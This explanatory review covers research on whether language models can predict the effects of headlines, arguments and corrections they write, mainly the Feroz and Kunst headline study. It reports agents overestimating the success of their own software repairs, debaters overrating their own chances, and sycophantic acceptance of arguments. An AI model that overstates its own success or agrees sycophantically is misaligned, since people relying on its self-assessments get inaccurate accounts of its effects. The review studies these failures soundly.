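# Can language models judge the effects of their own interventions on people?

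## What does it mean for a model to judge its own effect?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes text in reply to text. People use such models to write arguments, health messages, advertisements and corrections of false claims, all meant to change what a reader believes, trusts or does. The models can also estimate whether this writing will work. A *self-assessment* is a model's estimate of the effect or success of something it produced. To find out whether a self-assessment is accurate, someone has to show the text to people and measure its effect on them.

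In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini soften the charged words in headlines from the liberal American outlet MSNBC. The same model then answered questions in the role of 176 Republican readers. Its answers implied that the new wording would raise trust by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale, but among 176 actual Republicans the difference was 0.05 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

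### Measuring an effect on people

The softened headline is an *intervention*, an output meant to change a person's beliefs, judgements or behaviour. The trust rating is the *outcome*, the thing researchers measure afterwards. A rating by itself reveals little about the rewording, because readers would have given the original headline some rating too. Researchers therefore add a *control condition*, in which people see the original text or no message at all. The *treatment effect* is the difference between the two:

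treatment effect = average outcome with the intervention − average outcome without it

*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment that shows why subtracting the baseline matters. Goldstein and colleagues gave people a propaganda article written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and 43.5% of the readers then agreed with its thesis. Among people who had read no article, 24.4% agreed. The treatment effect was therefore about 19 percentage points, less than half of what the 43.5% figure alone suggests.

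The comparison is fair only if the two groups are alike at the start. J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations*, a guide from a network of researchers who test social policies, gives the example of a study of whether identification cards would help poor Indonesian households get their full share of subsidised rice. If local officials had chosen who received cards, those running corrupt or inefficient distributions might have kept their own communities out. The cards would then have gone to places where the programme already worked, and would have looked more effective than they were. A *randomised experiment* avoids this by assigning the intervention by coin flip or lottery. The groups will still differ somewhat by chance, but less so as they get larger, and statistical methods show how large a difference chance alone could plausibly produce. Researchers call an effect "not significant"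 when it falls within that range, though it may still be a little above or below zero.

Experimenters can randomly assign individual trials, not just people, to conditions. Feroz and Kunst showed every reader ten headlines and randomly chose which to soften, so they could compare each reader's responses to original and softened headlines.

The choice of outcome also matters. Noels and colleagues separate measured changes in belief, attitude or behaviour from ratings of how persuasive a message seems, since a reader can find an argument well made and keep the same opinion. A model that grades texts in place of human raters (LLM-as-judge) usually rates how persuasive they seem.

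### Three ways to get an estimate from a model

The simplest way to have a model judge its own effect is to ask for a forecast. The researcher describes the message, the audience and the survey question, and the model states how far the average answer will move. The forecast is in the same units as the treatment effect, so anyone can compare the two. However, an average does not show which readers will respond, and a correct forecast may come from memory if the study's results were in the model's training text.

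A more elaborate method uses *simulated participants*, which many papers call "silicon participants". Each is a model prompted with a person's profile and asked to answer a study's questions as that person would. The researcher writes a profile (a 40-year-old conservative man, say), shows the model one version of the message and records the answer. After repeating this for many profiles with both versions, the researcher subtracts one average from the other, as in an experiment on people, so the model never states an effect itself. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) also describes a richer variant, the "digital twin", in which the prompt contains one real person's earlier survey answers or interviews.

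This method yields an answer for every profile, so it can in principle show who responds as well as how much the average changes. According to *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026), however, invented profiles support predictions only about a population. Predictions about individuals require profiles matched to real people, and even then their quality is uncertain.

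Simulated answers can also look realistic and still give the wrong effect. Suppose real people average 60 out of 100 without a message and 62 with it, while simulated people average 61 and 67. The simulated averages are off by only 1 and 5 points, but they imply an effect of 6 points instead of 2. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, looked for this problem in data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in a test of eleven climate interventions. Three language models reproduced individual answers about as well as two ordinary statistical models fitted to human data. But their estimates of treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the statistical models. Choosing the prompt that produced the most realistic answers increased the error in the effects in eight of nine combinations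 of model and outcome.

One difficulty is that the two simulated groups may not be alike. With real people, random assignment makes the groups similar on average. In a simulation, the message is part of the prompt, so changing it can also change the sort of person the model portrays, even when the written profile stays the same. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) credits this finding to Lin and colleagues.

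Results also depend a good deal on the set-up. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) tried 252 combinations of model, settings, profile detail and question format on the same two psychological scales. Combinations that matched human data well on one criterion often did badly on another. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) uses simulated users to compare designs before release. In one comparison, a revision of an engagement letter (a contract between a firm and its client) beat another by 17.25 percentage points in simulated acceptance when the simulated users had profiles, but lost by 15.50 points when they didn't. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the missing profiles may not explain the whole reversal, but a developer who ran only one version would not have seen it.

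Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) state in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* that an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of something, is correct by design when run on people but needs certain assumptions to hold when run on simulated people. Nobody can check those assumptions in advance for a truly novel intervention, the kind for which a simulation would save the most.

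The remaining method is to ask the model afterwards whether it succeeded. Most work on this concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) study the probability that an agent built on a given model succeeds at a task, given the information available when someone asks. They asked models to estimate this probability before, during and after attempts to repair software. When reviewing finished repairs, Google's Gemini 3 Pro estimated an average 77% chance of success, but 22% of the repairs worked.

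An after-the-fact report suits tasks with a clear pass or fail, where the finished work contains the evidence. It suits persuasion less well, because a model that rereads its own message gets no new information about the reader. Even when the reader replies and agrees, there is no control condition, and the same person might have agreed without the message.

### Four kinds of accuracy

"The model predicted the result" can mean several things, and a model may be good at one and bad at another.

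The least demanding judgment is *direction*, or whether the intervention raises or lowers the outcome. High scores on direction can mislead, because a model that predicts an effect everywhere will look accurate as long as most of the tested interventions work. Hullman and colleagues discuss a large comparison by Cui, Li and Zhou in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects in 156 published experiments. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

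*Ranking* means judging which of several interventions works best. Researchers often summarise how well a model does this with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is highest when predictions and results rise together along a straight line.

*Size* is how large the effect is. *Overestimation* is predicting a larger effect or a higher success rate than the one measured. It differs from believing that one is better than others. *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group* gives the example of a person who expects six correct answers out of ten and gets four, which is an overestimate regardless of how the rest of the class scored. *Calibration* is agreement between stated estimates or probabilities and what happens. If a calibrated model gives each of many messages a 70% chance of success, about 70% of them succeed.

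Good ranking does not imply good calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two formulas that British doctors could use to predict heart disease. The formulas were almost equally good at telling patients who would fall ill from those who would not, scoring 0.771 and 0.776 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the second formula overestimated the risks. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the first.

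A model can judge an intervention's average effect correctly and still be wrong about who responds to it. A characteristic of people that changes how strongly an intervention affects them, such as trust in the media, is called a *moderator*.

In an invented example, a health agency has a model write four messages inviting people to book a flu vaccination, and the model predicts the effect of each. The agency then runs a randomised experiment in which 20% of the people who receive no message book an appointment.

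| Message | Booked after the message | True effect (points) | Predicted effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21% | 1 | 3 |
| B | 22% | 2 | 6 |
| C | 23% | 3 | 9 |
| D | 24% | 4 | 12 |

The model predicts the direction of all four effects correctly and ranks them in the right order. The correlation between the last two columns is exactly 1 because every prediction is three times the true effect. But the predictions are too high by 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, or 5 on average.

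Whether the overestimate matters depends on the decision. An agency that has already decided to send one message will correctly choose D. But if a mailing must add at least 5 points to pay for itself, the predictions imply that B, C and D are all worth sending, when none of them is. Dividing each prediction by three would correct the error, but the agency can learn that ratio only by testing messages on people, and the ratio may vary between real messages.

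Suppose message D adds 8 points among people under 40, who make up half the population, and nothing among the rest. A model that predicted 4 points overall but attributed the whole effect to the older half would get the average effect right. An agency that used this prediction to mail only the older half would gain nothing.

Published results similarly show that models can be better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, used simulated participants to predict 469 effects from 70 American survey experiments. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects but were systematically too large.

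### Whose message, and whose estimate

In strict self-assessment, the same model writes the intervention and estimates its effect. The o3-mini result meets that condition. Feroz and Kunst also had five other OpenAI models play readers of the same headlines, but those models were estimating the effect of another model's work. The software study comes close, since the reviewing and repairing agents run on the same model, but its outcome is working code, with no reader to persuade. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports a different kind of strict case, in which models debated each other and estimated their own chances of winning. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates should average 50%, but they averaged 73% at the opening and 83% at the close.

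Most of the evidence is about interventions that the model did not write. Researchers devised both the survey experiments that Ashokkumar and colleagues collected and the climate interventions in Li and Ji's data. These studies show how well a model predicts people's reactions in general, which any self-assessment depends on, but they cannot show whether a model rates its own text more generously than someone else's. Testing that requires varying who wrote the text while keeping the estimating model the same.

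A model could write persuasive messages and still be a poor judge of which ones work, or for whom. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that a model may persuade people with memorised arguments, stock rhetorical techniques or facts new to the listener, none of which requires it to represent what the listener believes.

The distinction matters in practice when a system writes messages, scores them by its own estimates of their effect and sends the highest-scoring ones, because people's real reactions are then not used in the decision. If the estimates are too high, the system will send messages that change nothing and stop searching for better ones.

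## What happened when a model rewrote news headlines and predicted readers' reactions?

Feroz and Kunst's study of news headlines is the most direct test so far of whether a model can judge its own effect on people, because o3-mini both rewrote the headlines and simulated the readers. In one experiment, o3-mini only replaced charged words with milder ones, and real conservative readers' ratings barely changed. In the other, it rewrote the headlines more thoroughly, and their ratings improved. Simulated conservatives responded clearly to both kinds of rewriting.

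Many American conservatives distrust liberal news outlets. A model could reword everything those outlets publish, which no staff of editors could do. Earlier researchers had found that people judge news text to be less biased after a model revises it. But a reader who notices neutral wording may still suspect the outlet of leaving things out. Feroz and Kunst therefore asked whether rewriting makes readers more willing to trust a headline and consider its point of view. They also asked whether a publisher could use the same model to check the results without human readers.

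### The headlines and the rewrites

On 26 April 2025 the researchers took the 20 newest opinion pieces about American news from MSNBC's website and showed the headlines to 121 conservatives. They kept the ten that these readers trusted least, with average ratings between 3.38 and 4.01 on a seven-point scale. Readers in the experiments saw only the headline and a short description, which is often all people see of a news story. One analysis that Feroz and Kunst cite estimated that nobody clicked on 59% of the links shared on Twitter.

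o3-mini rewrote each item separately, following written rules and three worked examples. In both experiments it had to keep the facts and the criticism, and make at most two edits per sentence unless more were strictly necessary. For the first experiment it could only replace emotionally charged words with milder synonyms. For the second it could restructure whole sentences, and its instructions asked for wording that "aligns with a conservative communication style". So the reframed headlines involved deeper editing and were also aimed at a particular audience, and the study cannot separate the two.

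One of the ten headlines read "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate". Under the word-substitution rules, o3-mini changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission". The reframed version said the president's action was "viewed as permitting discrimination", which turned MSNBC's outright accusation into an opinion held by unnamed people. The reframed description also gave the White House's stated aim, simpler hiring regulations, before mentioning possible discrimination.

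Edits like these can change what a headline claims. Separate groups of conservative raters compared each original with its rewrite and scored the similarity of meaning from 1 to 7. The average was 5.74 for word substitution and 5.31 for reframing, but raters reported a change in the factual claims in 24.0% of judgments for word substitution and 38.1% for reframing. Some of the effect of reframing could therefore come from altered content, though the estimated effects barely changed when the researchers adjusted for how similar raters found each pair.

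### The readers and their simulated counterparts

The first experiment included 176 conservatives from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers excluded three others who failed attention checks. The second experiment, in July 2025, used the same ten headlines with 176 new conservatives and 172 liberals. The researchers added liberals because a milder headline might put off MSNBC's own audience, a result known as a *backfire effect*.

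After reading each headline, readers rated its trustworthiness, its completeness (whether it told the whole story) and their openness to considering its perspective, each from 1 to 7. Later they saw the headlines again and rated each from 0 to 6 for bias against their own political side. They also reported how familiar each topic was and filled in questionnaires on three possible moderators: trust in the media, cognitive flexibility (readiness to consider alternatives and adapt) and in-group identification (how much being conservative or liberal matters to their identity).

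The researchers simulated each conservative in the first experiment by giving o3-mini the person's age, gender, race, three questionnaire scores and familiarity with each topic. The model then rated the ten headlines in one reply, in the same mix of original and rewritten versions that the person had seen. The researchers repeated this in the second experiment for the 332 readers who had completed all the questionnaires.

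This is far more information than a typical simulation uses. Errors in the results are hard to attribute to differences between the simulated and real samples, at least in the traits the researchers measured. The prompt did not reveal the experiment, so nothing in it indicated that o3-mini was rating its own rewrites. Feroz and Kunst preregistered their predictions about the human readers, but the comparison with simulated readers was exploratory.

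### Milder words moved only the simulated readers

The table shows the effects of word substitution, measured in points on the rating scales. A negative number for perceived bias means the rewritten headlines seemed less biased. The 95% interval is the range of true effects that fits the human data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Effect on people | 95% interval for people | Effect in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
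| Perceived bias | −0.09 | −0.22 to 0.04 | −0.44 |
| Trust | 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Completeness | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Openness | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.16 | 0.29 |

None of the human effects is distinguishable from zero. All four simulated effects lie outside the human intervals, so the experiment was large enough to rule out effects as big as the simulated ones, though 176 readers may have been too few to detect a small improvement. In a direct statistical comparison, people and simulation also differed significantly on every outcome.

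Another 100 conservatives did notice the rewording when they saw both versions of each headline side by side. They rated the originals 63.1 out of 100 for anti-conservative bias and the rewrites 59.4, a difference of 3.7% of the scale. The simulated readers' difference of 0.44 points is about 7% of their scale, although they never saw two versions of the same headline. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the simulated readers seem to have been more sensitive to the wording than people who compared the versions directly.

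Feroz and Kunst infer that o3-mini treats bias as a matter of word choice, while readers react to how a story presents the issue. For example, a reader who recognises the outlet's argument may distrust the headline whatever adjectives it contains. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it.

The researchers repeated the simulation with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. All four effects were highly significant with each model, as they were with o3-mini. But the sizes of the effects are more informative than their significance, because simulated answers vary much less than human ones, which makes small effects easier to detect. For trust, the 95% interval in o3-mini's simulation ran from 0.23 to 0.32, much narrower than the human interval for the same number of readers and headlines. The simulated effect on perceived bias ranged from −0.24 to −0.44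 across the six models, compared with −0.10 for people in the same analysis.

### Reframing worked, though usually by less than simulated

Reframing improved conservatives' ratings on all four outcomes. The figures below come from a joint analysis of real and simulated readers in the second experiment. The last column is the simulated effect divided by the human effect.

| Outcome | Simulated conservatives | Human conservatives | Ratio |
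|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived bias | −0.96 | −0.38 | 2.5 |
| Trust | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.2 |
| Completeness | 0.48 | 0.19 | 2.5 |
| Openness | 0.53 | 0.32 | 1.7 |

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of every effect. Its errors in size were large for perceived bias and completeness, and smaller for openness. The evidence that o3-mini overestimated the gain in trust among conservatives is weak, because the interval for simulated conservatives (0.40 to 0.60) overlaps the one for human conservatives (0.31 to 0.51). The gap was wider when the researchers analysed the two samples separately (0.54 against 0.37), so the conclusion depends partly on the statistical method.

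Across the whole sample, including liberals, the simulated and human effects on trust and openness did not differ significantly. For openness, the averages were close because the simulation overestimated the effect on conservatives and underestimated the effect on liberals. Simulated conservatives became more open by 0.53 points, compared with 0.32 for real conservatives. Simulated liberals became less open by 0.03 points, while real liberals became more open by 0.10. The average increase was about 0.25 points in the simulation and 0.21 among people.

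A publisher using o3-mini's simulation to choose between the two styles of rewriting would have chosen correctly. In separate analyses, the effect on conservatives' trust was 0.27 points higher for reframing than for word substitution in the simulation, and 0.32 points higher among human readers. The comparison is rough because different people took part three months apart. But it suggests that the simulation could rank a stronger intervention above a weaker one even though it wrongly predicted that the weaker one would work. If the publisher had tested only word substitution, the simulated result would have supported using it, even though it had almost no effect on readers.

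The ratios in the table are not an easy way to correct the simulated effects either. Dividing the simulated effect of word substitution on trust by 1.2 gives about 0.22 points, more than four times the 0.05 points the researchers measured in people.

Newer OpenAI models did no better. For the whole sample, the six models' estimates of the change in perceived bias ranged from −0.30 to −0.58, while the actual effect on human readers was −0.16. GPT-5, the newest, produced the largest overestimates on three of the four outcomes.

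### Errors about who responds

The simulations also misjudged which readers reframing would affect. Among human readers, it worked best on those who trusted the media least. Reframing raised trust in the headline by 0.36 points for readers whose media trust was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) below average, compared with 0.17 points for those one standard deviation above. Perceived bias and openness showed the same pattern.

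Simulated conservatives showed the reverse, with trust rising 0.39 points among those with low media trust and 0.70 among those with high media trust. Feroz and Kunst suggest that real readers who already trust the media find the original headlines acceptable, which leaves little to improve, while distrustful readers are surprised by a headline less slanted than they expected. A publisher relying on the simulation would have aimed the rewrites at conservatives with high media trust, the group of conservatives that the rewrites helped least.

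In-group identification made no detectable difference to how people responded, but o3-mini's simulated readers responded more strongly on perceived bias, trust and openness when their profiles described a strong political identity. Identity strengthened the effects on trust and openness in all six models.

These comparisons deserve some caution because the researchers tested three moderators on four outcomes, and with twelve tests some could look significant by chance. The three human results for media trust had p-values of .014, .021 and .046. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect.) None is below the threshold of about .004 that a strict correction for twelve tests would require. The simulated influence of identity on trust was also small, at 0.07 points per standard deviation. An influence of that size would be difficult to detect in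 people, because the human estimate for media trust was uncertain by about 0.08 points either way.

An independent experiment also supports the finding that the most distrustful readers have the most to gain. In *Using Generative AI to Increase Skeptics' Engagement with Climate Science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025) had Meta's Llama 3 rewrite headlines about climate research so that they would not clash with the views of climate sceptics. They showed original or rewritten versions to 2,000 Americans in an imitation social media feed. The rewrites increased upvotes by 11 percentage points among sceptics but made no significant difference among people who accept that humans are warming the planet. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, and the difference held in all eight versions of their analysis. Doubting climate science is not the same as distrusting the media, but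 both experiments found the largest effects among the readers least inclined to accept the original headlines.

Feroz and Kunst propose that the models gave identity so much weight because political identity is more prominent in training data than the subtler workings of media trust. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), a study of simulated political discussion, suggests that the prompts may also have contributed. With a full profile, GPT-4o mini's simulated people attributed every good trait to their own party and every bad one to the other. Only removing party identification from the profiles changed the gap between the parties. A prompt that describes someone as a strongly committed Republican may likewise produce a caricature of one, though nobody has tested this explanation on the headline data.

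Three of the six simulations also wrongly predicted that liberals would respond badly to the reframed headlines. Actual liberals trusted them slightly more than the originals, by 0.16 points, and did not rate them significantly worse on any outcome. o3-mini, which wrote the headlines, did not make this mistake, as its simulated liberals showed no significant drop. But a publisher who consulted one of the models that did might have abandoned an effective rewrite for fear of alienating loyal readers.

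The largest discrepancy between people and the simulation involved familiarity with the topic, not the rewriting. In the first experiment, people who were one standard deviation more familiar with a topic rated its headline 0.87 points more trustworthy. In the simulation the difference was only 0.03 points, even though the prompts included each person's familiarity ratings. In the second experiment, the difference was 0.89 points for people and 0.12 in the simulation.

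Feroz and Kunst conclude that o3-mini does not adequately represent how previous exposure to an issue shapes trust. Part of the gap between the simulated and human answers may instead come from how people fill in surveys. Some people give high numbers to almost any question, and this habit alone makes their answers about familiarity and trust rise together. A simulated reader without the habit would show a weaker connection. Either way, the simulated answers do not reproduce the strong link between familiarity and trust in the human answers, and a model that misses what makes readers trust a headline is unlikely to predict well what will change their minds about it.

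### Did o3-mini overrate its own work?

The paper's data fully support the claim that simulated readers run on six OpenAI models overreacted to headlines that o3-mini had rewritten. The paper's title makes a broader claim, that language models "overestimate their own effectiveness", but only o3-mini was assessing its own rewrites.

If o3-mini favoured its own writing, it should have estimated larger effects than the other models did. The evidence is mixed. For word substitution, its estimate of the change in perceived bias was at the high end of the range across models. For reframing, GPT-5 usually estimated larger effects than o3-mini, so a model can evidently make the same error about headlines it did not write. The study included no headlines rewritten by human editors or other models, so it cannot establish whether o3-mini favoured its own writing.

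o3-mini only simulated the readers and was never asked to forecast the effect of the rewording. If asked directly how far a few milder synonyms would move the average Republican, it might have answered "hardly at all", or it might have overestimated the effect by even more than it did when simulating readers. The study therefore doesn't show whether asking directly, before paying for human readers, would have revealed that word substitution fails.

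The difference matters because role-play can create effects of its own if changing the message also changes the sort of person the model portrays. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) attribute this drift to gaps in a short profile, which the model fills in from the rest of the prompt. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to a health coach. If the coach uses technical language about exercise, the model may start to portray a serious athlete. If the coach speaks in general terms, it may portray someone less active. Any difference in the simulated man's satisfaction then comes partly from the model portraying two different people.

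Lin and colleagues tested for this drift by asking the simulated people about things that no message could change, such as their race or citizenship. Most of the models they tested gave different answers depending on which message the prompt contained. The researchers then added the same extra details to the profiles for both messages. The estimated effects changed at first and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates, and it could make an effect look larger or smaller. Adding general facts such as income and education sometimes made the drift worse, while adding answers to questions closely related to the topic tended to reduce it.

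Drift could explain part of the gap in the headline study. o3-mini might portray an angrier Republican when given a harsh headline than when given a mild one. This is less likely than in most simulations because the profiles included each person's attitudes towards the media and their own political side, and because o3-mini rated all ten headlines in a single reply. The same portrayed reader therefore responded to both original and rewritten headlines. The portrayal could still shift slightly from one headline to the next, and Feroz and Kunst did not ask the control questions that would reveal this.

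The human data also have limits. All ten headlines came from one outlet in one month, and the researchers picked them because conservatives distrusted them. Such headlines have unusual room for improvement, so reframing may improve ordinary headlines less. The statistical models allowed the effect to differ between readers but not between headlines, so the reported intervals do not include the uncertainty about whether another ten headlines would give the same result.

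Each outcome was a reader's answer to a single question. Someone who says they are open to a perspective may never click on the article, and a headline that seems more trustworthy need not change anyone's opinion of the Civil Rights Act. Readers may also have guessed the purpose of the study and answered accordingly, though none of them saw two versions of one headline during the main ratings. Bago and colleagues counted upvotes and bookmarks for 28 headlines. Their results make it somewhat more plausible that rewriting affects choices as well as ratings, although the 7-point rise in bookmarks among sceptics was not statistically significant. Their experiment included no simulated readers, so it doesn't show whether Llama 3 could have predicted the result.

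The study shows that a rewriting system may need a lot of human checking. A professional fact-checker rejected 19 of 47 rewritten headlines as not accurate or relevant enough, although all 47 had already passed a test with sceptical readers. If a simulated reader finds such a headline more trustworthy, that response doesn't reveal the problem. Feroz and Kunst acknowledge that the same reframing could also make people more receptive to false news.

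### Would a newer model do better?

All six models in the headline study came from OpenAI, and the newest dates from 2025, so results for other models might differ. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models reproduced the pattern of a human experiment while others exaggerated its effects. Nobody appears to have repeated the headline study with a 2026 model.

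The closest test is in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate the participants of two published experiments on climate attitudes. Each simulation used a profile based on the participant's earlier answers. Other researchers had written the experiments' messages, which told people how many of their compatriots support climate action, so the study tested the model's ability to predict the effects of messages but not to judge the effects of its own.

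In one experiment, with 4,003 Americans, the message hardly changed people's intentions to speak up about the climate (by 0.007 standard deviations). The effect on Sonnet 5.5's simulated people was 0.028. In the other, with 3,361 people in eleven countries, the effect on intentions to discuss climate change was 0.031 for humans and 0.040 for simulated people. The statistical analysis ruled out an overestimate larger than 0.08 standard deviations in either experiment. By comparison, o3-mini overestimated the effect of word substitution on trust by about 0.22 points, or roughly 0.13 standard deviations, based on the standard deviation of around 1.7 points in conservatives' ratings of the original headlines.

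Shao and colleagues explain that this match is weak evidence of progress, because when the true effect is close to zero, a program that ignored the message and always predicted "no change" would pass the same test. They therefore also examined an outcome that had changed in people. Americans who read the message raised their estimates of how common support for climate action is by 0.351 standard deviations. Sonnet 5.5's simulated readers raised theirs by 0.065, less than a fifth as much, and four other models also fell short of the human change. The researchers singled out this result after seeing the data, so it is tentative, but the error is in the opposite direction from o3-mini's.

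Sonnet 5.5 recognised the study in all 20 calls that checked for this, so memory may have helped it with the first experiment. However, it could not reproduce the true level of public support that the message reported.

Shao and colleagues also simulated an experiment in which the intervention came from a language model. In the original study, groups of five people had to pool facts that each member held separately, and a model facilitated some of the groups. The facilitator led human groups to mention 2.9 more facts. When Sonnet 5.5 played the group members and GPT-4o the facilitator, the gain was only 1.02 facts. Part of this underestimate arose because the simulated people shared information more readily than real ones. Sonnet 5.5's groups mentioned 27.24 of the 30 available facts without a facilitator, so a facilitator could add at most 2.76, less than the gain in human groups.

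Feroz and Kunst have published their data, materials and code, so anyone could rerun the simulation with a newer model and compare its predictions with the same human ratings. This would show whether the overreaction to milder words persists, provided the published results were not in the newer model's training data. However, the newer model would still be judging headlines that o3-mini wrote. To test whether it can predict reactions to its own headlines, researchers would have to have it write new ones, record its forecast and then recruit new readers.

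## Can models tell which arguments and corrections will work on people?

Arguments and corrections aim to change what people believe, whereas a rewritten headline changes how they see a story. In April 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, in which models wrote arguments and people reported whether their opinions had changed. The researchers also tried to replace the human readers with models, but this failed. They suggested that models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read (*sycophancy*), or lack the social reasoning needed to judge persuasion. Later research partly supports the last two explanations, but has also found models that reject arguments people found convincing.

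### Anthropic's attempt to replace human readers

The study had 3,832 participants and covered 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. It used two opposing claims on each topic. Five Claude models and a group of human writers produced arguments of about 250 words for these 56 claims. Each reader rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated their support again. An argument's score was the average change among three readers. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, changed readers' ratings about as much as the human writers did.

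A change between two ratings can overstate an argument's effect, because some readers may move their rating a point just to seem open-minded. The researchers also showed people arguments against plain facts, such as the temperature at which water freezes, and ratings hardly changed, so careless answering probably doesn't explain the results. This check is weaker evidence against politeness, since someone might give way a little on space policy but not on the freezing point of water.

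To automate the study, the researchers had models generate claims and arguments, then measured shifts in models' views instead of people's. The scores "did not correlate well with human judgments". Anthropic gave no figures for this attempt, so it is hard to tell how badly the models did or why. The human scores were also noisy, because most readers moved by one point or not at all, and another three readers could easily have given the same argument a different score. Even someone who was excellent at predicting the average reader's response would have matched these scores imperfectly.

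Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's released data for a simpler test in *Persuade Me if You Can*. They asked three models to pick the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim. GPT-4o was right 54.6% of the time, GPT-4o mini 51.6% and Meta's Llama 3 70B 49.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Even when the two arguments' human scores differed by more than a point, all three models were right only about 55% of the time. Noise in the human scores probably explains some of this failure. The models could not have been favouring their own arguments, because people and Claude models had written all of them.

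Bozdag and colleagues then trained a small Llama model as a judge. GPT-4o mini wrote arguments, each followed by a version that was supposed to be more persuasive, and the Llama model learned from 10,000 examples to prefer the second version. On Anthropic's pairs, it picked the argument that had persuaded people more only 47.2% of the time. Learning to recognise GPT-4o mini's changes did not help it identify the arguments that had worked on people.

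### Judging replies that changed someone's mind

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster marks it with a delta (Δ). In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) assembled 3,016 pairs of replies from an archive of these discussions from 2016. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models read each reply separately, played the role of the original poster and decided whether the reply had changed their view. People wrote all the replies, so the study tests how well models judge human arguments.

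The researchers measured the models' agreement with the posters by *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half of the replies had earned a delta, so chance agreement is 50% no matter how many replies a model accepts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest agreement of the eight models. It agreed with the posters on 58.9% of replies, which gives a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.178. GPT-4o mini had the lowest, with about 54% agreement and a kappa of 0.079.

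No judge could have scored 1 on this test. The prompts gave no information about the posters beyond the post itself, and a reply without a delta may still have started a conversation that later changed the poster's mind. Some of the models may have been trained on these discussions, since the archive had been public for about ten years, but they still did little better than chance.

The models had similar error rates but made different kinds of errors. The table shows three models playing the poster, and one of them again as an outside observer predicting the poster's reaction. The last column is calculated from the two before it. An accurate model would have accepted 50%.

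| Model and role | Effective replies it rejected (% of all replies) | Ineffective replies it accepted (% of all replies) | Total share it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as poster | 8.0 | 37.6 | 79.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, as poster | 21.7 | 21.8 | 50.1% |
| GLM-4.7, as poster | 30.9 | 13.4 | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as observer | 38.2 | 8.6 | 20.4% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was receptive and greatly overestimated how often the replies had worked. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller of two Qwen models also tended to overestimate this. GLM-4.7 was resistant and underestimated how often the replies had worked, as did GPT-4o mini and the larger Qwen model. MiniMax-M2.5 accepted almost exactly the right number of replies but often the wrong ones. A forecast of the overall success rate can therefore be accurate but nearly useless for choosing between messages.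 The researchers built the pairs so that 50% of the replies had worked, so these gaps do not show how far off each model would be on the forum itself.

All eight models became more resistant when they moved from the role of poster to that of observer. Gemini's acceptance rate on the same replies fell from about 80% to 20%, while its total error hardly changed (45.6% and 46.8%). A developer who asked it how often these arguments succeed would get a very different answer depending on the role in the prompt. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to sycophancy, because a model playing the poster receives the challenger's reply as a message addressed to it. This fits Anthropic's second explanation, but three of the models were resistant even as the poster.

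Longer replies and replies with links were more likely to persuade both people and models, but other features affected the two differently. Replies that introduced words absent from the original post did better with people (an odds ratio of 1.15, where anything above 1 means a better chance of success) and worse with models (0.91). Confident wording such as "certainly" helped slightly with people and made no detectable difference to models. Words like "we" and "our" made models less likely to accept a reply but had no reliable effect on people. Models were also more likely to change their view when the original post contained many first-person words such as "I" and "my", but these words had no bearing on whether the actual posters changed theirs.

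Models seemed to undervalue emotion as well. Replies that relied only on emotional appeals persuaded 42% of real posters but an average of 24% of simulated ones. The human figure is uncertain because there were only about 60 such replies, or 1% of the data. Replies that combined an emotional appeal with an appeal to personal experience or authority persuaded simulated posters more often than real ones (49% against 43%).

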